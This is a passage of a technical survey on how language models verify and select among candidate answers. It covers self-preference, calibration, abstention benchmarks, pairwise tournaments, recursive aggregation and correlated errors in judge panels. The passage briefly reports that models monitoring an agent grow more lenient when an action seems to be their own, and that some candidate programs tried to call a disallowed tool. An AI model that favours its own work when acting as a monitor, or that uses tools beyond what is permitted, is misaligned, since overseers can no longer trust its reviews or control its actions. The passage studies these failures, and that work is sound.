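- They replaced each image with the most similar one in the dataset. The models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80% of the correct ones. Some replacements may have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image.
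- They marked the relevant part of the image or cropped the image to it. Neither reliably helped the models to tell correct answers from wrong ones.
- They asked whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it, and told the model one of the region's coordinates. The coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. The other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, gave 44%.

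The last result suggests that a check works better when it targets the fact that distinguishes an answer from the alternatives. Jin and colleagues built a procedure around this idea. The model first answers again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show for one of them to be right. It answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, then decides which of the two the observation supports.

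In an early trial, this approach withdrew 24% of false acceptances but also 12% of true ones. Applied to the verifier in the example, it would lower the false acceptance rate from 70% to 53% and the true acceptance rate from 96% to 84%. If an answer had a 50% chance of being correct before verification, acceptance would raise that chance to 61%, compared with 58% without this approach.

Medical images are an unusually hard case. In a smaller comparison, the same kinds of model accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones.

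### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from another source. When a model selects among its own answers, self-preference doesn't change their ranking if it raises every score by the same amount. It makes selection worse if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models favor their own wrong answers. They had six models judge 20,394 wrong answers without telling them which model had written each one, and adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. That increase would raise a 60% chance of accepting a wrong answer to between 78% and 93%.

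A second experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The models favored their own answers in both cases, but the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2 to 12). The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4 and averaged about 3 for the other five models, two of which had a stronger preference for their correct answers. Self-preference may therefore damage selection as well as acceptance, but the evidence depends heavily on Gemma-4.

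Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether two models, MiMo-v2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed a weak set of tests. The models read the programs without running them. The table gives their AUROC scores.

| Judge | Its own programs | Programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.64 | 0.79 |
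| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The two columns use different programs, and a strong model's bugs are probably subtler, so the difference between the columns doesn't show that judges overlook their own errors. When Zhang had MiMo and DeepSeek judge both their own and each other's programs, all four combinations scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the programs rather than from whether the judge wrote them. Each model scored slightly lower on its own programs than the other model did on them, by 0.025 and 0.048. Both intervals include zero, so the models may or may not be slightly worse at spotting their own errors.

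Even these weak scores may overstate how well the judges select programs. About four fifths of the wrong programs came from tasks with no correct program in the same pool, so a judge could score above chance just by recognising tasks with weak tests.

Zhang also reviews other work on self-preference, and the results are mixed:

- Mahbub and Feng found that the preference fell when they altered the text to hide who wrote it, then returned as they removed more of the differences in style.
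- Khullar and colleagues found that models monitoring an agent were more lenient when the layout of the conversation implied that the action was their own. A sentence saying so had no such effect.
- Guey and Bougault found no detectable self-preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had approved.

In Zhang's test of explicit authorship claims, telling DeepSeek that it had written a program tended to make it harsher on its own wrong programs and more lenient on MiMo's wrong programs. Telling MiMo the same thing had no clear effect. Telling a judge who wrote a candidate therefore does not reliably make it stricter.

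### When a self-check beats token probabilities

P(True) requires an extra call to the model, so it is worthwhile only if it does better than confidence scores that need almost no extra computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares them on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Each model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token, and Phalod measured how well each score separated correct picks from wrong ones.

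| Benchmark and model | AUROC of average log-probability | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) also clearly helped Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B, but did worse than log-probability for the DeepSeek model. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's score was below 0.5, so the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its correct ones. A different wording of the true-or-false question raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.548 to 0.620.

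A likely reason for the contrast is that a model that has learned a misconception will both choose it and judge it correct, whereas a reasoning error may not recur when the model checks its answer. Phalod warns that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to confirm this.

The large gain on ARC-Challenge partly reflects a weak baseline, whose score of 0.555 is close to chance. An option's total log-probability, not divided by its length, was often the stronger baseline. The models also had to give their verdict in a single token, without reasoning first. This might have hurt the DeepSeek model's judgments, since it was trained on a reasoning model's output.

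Like the results for Gnosis, Phalod's compare answers to different questions, so they don't measure selection directly.

### Knowing when not to answer

A selector also needs a way to detect when its pool may contain no correct answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, their chance of answering it correctly, which the paper calls P(IK), for "I know". The predictions were good on the kinds of questions used in training. A model trained only on trivia could also partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would answer correctly, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document that helped to answer the question.

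*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether current models decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

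Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Just before that model's release, Artificial Analysis (2025) had listed Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as the lowest, at 28%. The October 2026 version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, but this should barely affect the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers. Most of Google's improvement is therefore probably real.

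Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but it guesses more often than Gemini 4 Carbon when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.1's net score is 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. For Carbon, that share is 11% and the net score is 54, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. When Carbon gives an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

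A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model can tell whether its answers are right, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Carbon's combined figures are better evidence. If it declined questions at random, it would answer about 93% of the whole benchmark correctly if it attempted every question, yet no model gets more than 68% right. Carbon must therefore decline mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly.

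Fable 5.1's higher rate could mean that it can't tell which facts it doesn't know, or that it gives answers despite having low confidence in them. Asking it to rate each answer and comparing the ratings with the labels would help to separate these explanations.

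## Do comparing answers and spending more on checking close the gap?

Comparing answers and checking them more often both narrow the gap, but neither has closed it. A model usually judges a candidate better alongside others, and repeating the judgment makes the ranking more stable. Repetition doesn't help when the model consistently prefers a wrong answer, and those cases make up a growing share of the remaining errors. In other methods, the model reads several candidates and then writes a new answer. This can produce a correct answer even when every candidate is wrong, which oracle selection cannot do, but it can also lose a correct answer that only a few candidates gave.

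### Two hundred answers, each checked fifty times

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested how far self-verification can go with a very large budget. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, both answered the questions and judged the answers:

1. The model wrote 200 candidates for each question.
2. It checked each candidate up to 50 times in separate conversations. In each one, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. A candidate's score was the share of verdicts in its favor.
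3. If the three best candidates scored within five percentage points of one another and disagreed on the final answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The candidate that won the most pairings became the final choice.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | One sample | Vote over 200 | Self-verification | Oracle | Headroom recovered by vote | Headroom recovered by self-verification |
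|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30% | 70% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 49% | 59% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 23% | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 16% | 46% |

Self-verification beat the vote on all four benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME headroom is only ten questions, so the 70% is very uncertain. Running 10,000 checks on one AIME question, at about 13,000 tokens per check, cost roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks, as Zhao and colleagues did on the other benchmarks, would cut this to about $200.

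On one AIME problem, self-verification identified a correct answer that a majority vote would have missed. Of the 200 candidates, 124 answered 1, which was wrong, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct candidate had a verification score of 98%, compared with 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the most common one.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions where the pool contains a correct candidate, a judge's accuracy rose as the pool grew, even though the judge had more wrong answers to reject. They think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, and clear solutions are easier to verify. This fits Dorner and colleagues' result that selection in large pools depends on the very highest scores.

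### Why a second answer helps the judge

Much of the gain came from the pairwise comparisons in the third step. They raised the number of MATH problems that self-verification solved from 457, three fewer than the vote, to 467, and the number of LiveBench Math problems from 125 to 135. The three best candidates on MATH had an average score of nearly 90%, so the separate checks barely distinguished them.

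Language models often overlook an error in a long solution but can identify it when given its location. The point where two solutions diverge is a good place to start looking. Buvanesh and colleagues give the example of an HMMT problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers satisfying a set of equations. The equations allow two products, 576 and 1/576. Of 128 candidates from GPT-OSS-20B, 67 answered 576 because they assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, and only 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576.

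The same model then rated one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. It gave the solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of the ratings alone, and a 1 or a 2 in 17 of the group ratings. In one group, three solutions gave the answer 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the disagreement, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and gave the three wrong solutions a 1 and the correct one a 10.

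This only works if some answers in the group differ. With three other candidates drawn at random from that pool, there is about an 86% chance that at least one does not answer 576. That is close to the 85% of ratings in which the model caught the error, but a single example can't establish the cause.

A model that compares two answers can still choose the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of one correct and one wrong solution from their experiments. GPT-4o identified the correct solution only 43.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the reasoning model o1-preview did so 84.5% of the time.

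### A tournament of pairs

Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows from 120 for 16 candidates to 8,128 for 128. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a tournament called V1-Infer that uses far fewer comparisons. They also propose a method for training the judge.

In each comparison, the model reads two candidates and rates both from 1 to 10. A candidate's tournament score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that close results still count. For example, if a candidate wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is therefore 6/7, or 86%, although it won only one of the two comparisons.

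The tournament has two phases:

1. V1-Infer pairs the candidates at random so that each takes part in at least one comparison. It then gives more comparisons to any candidate with too few, choosing opponents with similar scores.
2. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs near neighbors that have not yet met, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It updates the scores and repeats this until the budget runs out, then returns the leader.

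The second phase uses the budget to compare closely matched candidates, since comparing a strong candidate with an obviously weak one reveals little. With 16 candidates, the largest budget in the main tests was 48 comparisons.

Singh and colleagues compared the tournament with pointwise scoring, in which the model rates each candidate alone on the same scale. With 16 candidates per problem, the tournament raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests from 66.1% to 73.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. GPT-OSS-20B also gained 10.0 points on HMMT, but that is only 3 of 30 problems.

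The tournament also did better than pointwise scoring when both used the same number of model calls, so extra calls could explain only part of its advantage. With 64 calls per problem for writing and judging together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on programming benchmarks with pointwise scoring and 45% with the tournament.

Pointwise scoring often failed because too many candidates got top marks. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 candidates received 10 out of 10, although only 4 were correct. Pointwise scoring picked a program that was too slow for large inputs, while the tournament picked a faster, correct one. On another problem, the only correct candidate received an 8 when scored alone and a wrong one received a 10, but the correct one won the tournament.

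The method also helped with real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them using only the issue description and the code changes, without running anything. The first fix worked for 26.3% of issues, the fix with the best pointwise score worked for 28.3%, and the tournament winner worked for 33.3%.

### Getting more from each judgment

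A judge that returns a whole number discards information. Suppose it gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. If it returns the most likely rating, both get a 5, but their expected ratings are 4.6 and 4.9.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, read these probabilities from the token where the judge writes its rating. Their score is

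score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ p(v) × value(v)

where v runs over 20 possible ratings and p(v) is the probability the judge gives to each. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the work meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

They tested each part on pairs of one successful and one failed run from Terminal-Bench V2, measuring how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the successful run higher.

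| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Using 20 rating tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Averaging 16 judgments instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Combining three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Whole-number ratings produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while expected ratings produced none. Breaking a tie helps only if the small difference in scores indicates which answer is better. In one case, Kwok and colleagues judged the same two runs 100 times. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 favored the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would give 56 correct choices on average. Expected ratings on the same scale gave 69 correct choices, and a 20-level scale gave 77. The finer scores helped, but even the 20-level scale favored the wrong run 23 times, while the whole-number ratings never favored it.

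To choose from a pool, Kwok and colleagues use a pivot tournament:

1. They arrange the candidates in a random circle and have the judge compare each one with its two neighbors. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any preference the judge has for one position.
2. The candidates with the best results become pivots.
3. The judge compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The candidate with the highest average result wins.

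Each comparison splits one win between two candidates. The method rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, then gives the first candidate 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of the win, where d is its score minus the second candidate's, and gives the second the rest. A candidate that leads by 0.3 gets 0.57 of the win.

With 20 candidates and 3 pivots, the pivot tournament takes at most 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 190. On Terminal-Bench V2, a single run from such a pool succeeded 52.6% of the time. V1's tournament reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons across the benchmark, the pivot tournament reached 66.2% with 4,723, and comparing every pair reached 67.4% with 13,111. Comparing every pair therefore took more than nine times as many comparisons as V1's tournament and added less than 3 points, on a benchmark of 89 tasks.

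The main results used smaller pools from stronger models:

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Pass@1 | Selected | Oracle | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

These results are not evidence about self-verification, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did not write any of the candidates. GPT-5.5 wrote the Terminal-Bench candidates. For SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote one candidate per issue.

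The gains are also small in absolute terms. On Terminal-Bench, selection solved 3 more tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench, the 76.1% is an average over three models, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8% on the public leaderboard. Always using its answer would have cost less and solved only about 7 fewer issues out of 500.

### Scoring random groups

SCORPIO, the method from Buvanesh and colleagues, drops the tournament altogether:

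1. Shuffle the candidates and divide them into groups of four.
2. In one call per group, have the model compare the four candidates and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Shuffle again and repeat for as many rounds as the budget allows.
4. Average each candidate's ratings and return the candidate with the highest average.

One round for 128 candidates takes 32 calls. On HMMT and a set of logic games, SCORPIO's best accuracy beat the better of pointwise scoring and V1's tournament by 2 to 7 points. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. SCORPIO also beat the pivot tournament by 8 points on HMMT when GPT-OSS-20B judged its own answers.

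Judging larger groups takes less compute per candidate but is harder. With groups of eight, the model made more consistent mistakes on LiveCodeBench, so Buvanesh and colleagues settled on four.

The two papers report conflicting results on whether choosing pairs carefully helps. Singh and colleagues found that their tournament beat random pairing on LiveCodeBench, 76.3% to 72.5%. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random groups of two gave steadier rankings than the tournament, and that these rankings were at least as accurate at higher budgets. The first result is a difference of 5 problems out of 131, with 16 candidates. The second averages 20 runs with 128 candidates, so it is probably more reliable for large pools. The scoring rules may also matter, because SCORPIO averages ratings, whereas V1 counts weighted wins, which depend more on the strength of a candidate's opponents.

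Checking can also start before the answers are finished. Buvanesh and colleagues used SCORPIO to rate partial solutions every 2,048 tokens and stop the lowest-rated quarter. With GPT-OSS-20B, this did about as well as DeepConf's confidence scores on AIME 2024, and its best accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 10 points higher than the next best method's. Rating each partial solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points across the tests, but the results still fell short of the oracle.

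### What more checking cannot remove

SCORPIO still left an average oracle gap of 14.3 points with two small models. A gap also remained with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and judged summaries of those attempts. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. The summaries may have left out some of the evidence it needed.

To find out why, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate for the same question. Let p be the chance that a full run of scoring rates the wrong candidate at least as high as the correct one. The average of p over all pairs is the ranking error, which they split using the identity

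p = p² + p(1 − p)

They call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. Variance is low when repeated runs put the pair in the same order, whether that order is right or wrong.

| Chance that the wrong candidate wins or ties | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

More checking makes the rankings steadier, but some wrong answers keep winning. Going from 10 to 20 SCORPIO rounds cut variance by 19% to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and benchmark. By extending the trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would eventually reach 91% to 99%.

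The name "bias" can mislead. A model that orders a pair by coin flip has no preference for the wrong answer, yet the pair adds 0.25 to squared bias. Noise can raise squared bias even when the model's average ratings are in the right order. Suppose a correct candidate's rating is 1 point higher on average, but the difference varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the variation is normal, the wrong candidate is ranked first 40% of the time after one round, 16% after 16 rounds and 2% after 64. Squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.03 and then almost to zero, although the model's underlying preference never changed. This is why measured bias drops at first as checking increases.

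Some of the remaining bias must still be systematic, because coin flips add equally to squared bias and variance, and squared bias is larger. The difference between their shares of the ranking error is the minimum share that comes from pairs in which the wrong candidate wins or ties more than half the time. After 20 rounds, that minimum is between 32% and 74%. If the extended trend is right, it rises to between 82% and 98%.

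A low ranking error does not ensure good selection either. Suppose a pool has 64 correct and 64 wrong candidates, and the model ranks one wrong candidate first but ranks all the other wrong candidates below the correct ones. The ranking error is only 1.6%, but the method returns a wrong answer. This kind of mistake is more likely in a larger pool. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the oracle gap for V1's tournament grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128.

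### Writing a new answer from several

A wrong solution may contain a correct step that another solution lacks. Aggregation methods therefore have the model read several candidates and write a new answer. The best-known version is recursive self-aggregation, or RSA, from Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*:

1. The model writes 16 candidates.
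2. The method draws 16 random sets of four from that pool.
3. For each set, the model reads the question and the four solutions and writes an improved one. The 16 new solutions replace the old pool.
4. After ten rounds, the method returns a random candidate from the final pool.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The vote and the self-verification method used the same number of generated answers as RSA.

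| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Sampling with self-verification | 48.2% | 32.8% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Revising one answer repeatedly | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| One round of aggregation | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Plurality vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | Not applicable | 48.2% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

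RSA did best on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, where the vote was slightly ahead. It also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids.

RSA writes new answers, so it can exceed the accuracy of an oracle choosing from the original pool. Its upper limit is the pass@N of the final pool, because it returns a candidate from that pool. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the accuracy of a random candidate approached this limit over successive rounds.

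When a model solves a problem that every candidate got wrong, it may have combined their work or solved the problem on a new attempt. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) separated these explanations by testing Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME and HMMT problems under two conditions. The model either read four candidates and wrote an answer, or tried the problem again without seeing them.

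| Correct candidates out of four | One round of aggregation | New attempt | Plurality vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

When all four candidates were wrong, aggregation beat the oracle, but a new attempt that ignored the candidates did even better. About 85% to 90% of aggregation's wrong answers in these cases repeated a candidate's answer. The model also wrote only 1,737 tokens on average after reading the candidates, compared with 8,310 in a new attempt, so it may have done less reasoning of its own.

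The model could combine partial results in a simple case. When the answer was the sum of two numbers and two wrong candidates each supplied one of the numbers, aggregation succeeded 76.7% of the time and a new attempt never did. Farmanfarmaian does not claim that wrong candidates are always harmful. The study tested one small model on 60 problems and cut each candidate off at its first answer.

Suppose these rates hold and half of all pools contain no correct candidate, a tenth contain one and the rest contain more. Aggregation and the oracle would both score about 50%, because aggregation's gains on the pools with no correct candidate would roughly offset its losses on the others. An oracle that could also make a new attempt whenever every candidate was wrong would score 64%. Beating the original oracle is therefore a weak test of a method that can make new attempts.

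### How correct minority answers disappear

With one correct candidate out of four, aggregation gave a wrong answer about a third of the time. In RSA, such losses can be permanent because each round replaces the whole pool. If one of 16 candidates is correct, it has a one-in-four chance of appearing in any set of four. Suppose the model keeps the correct answer two thirds of the time when the set includes it, and never produces it otherwise. The answer then has about a 5% chance of disappearing in the first round. If the model keeps it only a fifth of the time, the chance is 44%.

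Venkatraman and colleagues found that pass@N stayed fairly stable on the mathematics benchmarks but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. Singh and colleagues also found that pass@N fell from round to round on LiveCodeBench, with both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Correct programs were disappearing from the pool even as the average candidate improved.

A larger pool should protect rare answers, but it can also let rare mistakes spread. Buvanesh and colleagues ran RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench and found that increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates lowered final accuracy by 6 points while using about 16 times as much compute. On one problem, 5.8% of the original 128 responses tried to call an outside tool, which the benchmark did not allow, instead of giving a complete program, and this share rose to 40% after ten rounds.

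Selecting candidates between rounds reduced the damage. Buvanesh and colleagues scored each new pool with SCORPIO and built the next sets from the top half. On that problem, tool calls almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the benchmark, larger pools now improved accuracy instead of lowering it. On AIME 2025, Singh and colleagues also kept the better half of the pool, using pairwise scoring every two rounds. Accuracy reached 93.3%, in less time than RSA alone needed for a similar result. Pointwise scoring was slower than using no selection, so adding a judge to RSA helps only if the judge is good enough.

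## Are other models better judges than the one that answered?

Another model is often a better judge than the one that wrote the answer, especially if it comes from a different family. But language models share many of their mistakes, so even a large panel of models may be worth only two to four independent votes. Agreement within a panel is strong evidence that an answer is correct on mathematics problems, where wrong answers tend to differ, but much weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions.

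### Same family or different family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks included Sudoku, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as the Llama 3 models), and those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as:

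verifier gain = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Verifier gain is how much accuracy would rise if a system kept sampling until the verifier accepted an answer. A verifier can be accurate and still add little. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. Lu and colleagues also ran the resampling for 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and verifier gain predicted the results well.

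The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families.

Similarity between models seems to matter, as well as family. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were using a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

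Reasoning training made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but it reduced the gain from judging their own. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the advantage for other families may come from how Lu and colleagues averaged the results. The gain cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A strong model makes few mistakes, so it can gain little by judging its own answers, while its average for other families includes weaker models that make many. The higher false acceptance rates are better evidence of a real bias, although a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to catch.

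Other results are less favorable to outside judges. Hu's selector from a different family did worse than the one from the same family on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and Zhang's two models judged each other's programs about as well as their own. A judge from another family is a sensible default, but its ability matters too.

Judges helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and least on questions that depend on knowledge.

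### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer can ask several models to judge and take a vote, but the benefit depends on how often they are wrong together. To measure this, a researcher marks each judge's verdict on each question as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The error correlation, r, is the average correlation between the marks of each pair of judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

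For n judges, the effective number of votes is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, but averaging n correlated votes divides it only by this smaller number. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r.

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes on three sets of short inference problems. The first five judges supplied about 90% of the total. The full panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

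The limit of 2.6 applies to that panel and those tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges that compared pairs of responses were worth 3.5 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges with a correlation of 0.36, worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another version of a model already on the panel. This panel beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is worth few independent votes.

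The same discount applies when all the judges agree. Suppose ten judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million cases. If the ten votes carried only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, it would be wrong about once in 130.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured unanimous mistakes directly. They changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models from different companies whether the altered statements were true. All three accepted the same false statement 3.1 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was wrong, and 18.1 times as often when a name was wrong. The error correlations were similar, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. The ratio is probably larger for names because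 each judge missed fewer of them, so all three would have missed the same one less often by chance.

A system that asks for human help only when judges disagree would miss every false statement that the judges all accept. Zhou and Lin observed no such errors when they gave the same judges a trusted reference for each statement. This was a best case, because the references were known to be reliable and relevant.

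### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models had no access to documents or the internet. Here, the pool for each question is one answer from each model.

| Rule | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 74.6% | 0% |
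| Plurality vote of all 15 | 84.3% | 41% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 67% |
| Oracle | 98.4% | 100% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models often make the same mistakes. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, some of that overlap would occur by chance.

The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than a randomly chosen model. Only the best model was more accurate than the vote, and a developer could not have identified that model for certain without labels. The vote also gave the weakest model, which was 57.7% accurate, as much weight as Gemini.

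The oracle figure is weak evidence that the panel collectively knew the answers, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same company. This partly reflects ability, since two models that are usually right must usually agree. Still, company names are only a rough guide to whether models' errors will overlap.

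### Why two studies of agreement conflict

Two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about agreement between models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models did not reliably make answers more truthful. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that selecting answers by agreement between models worked as well as, or better than, using trained reward models.

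Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open-weight models 335 yes-or-no questions on facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. They tried choosing the answer by plurality vote, by highest confidence, and by votes weighted by confidence or by how popular the models expected an answer to be. None of these rules consistently beat a single answer, and all were at chance on the questions about future events.

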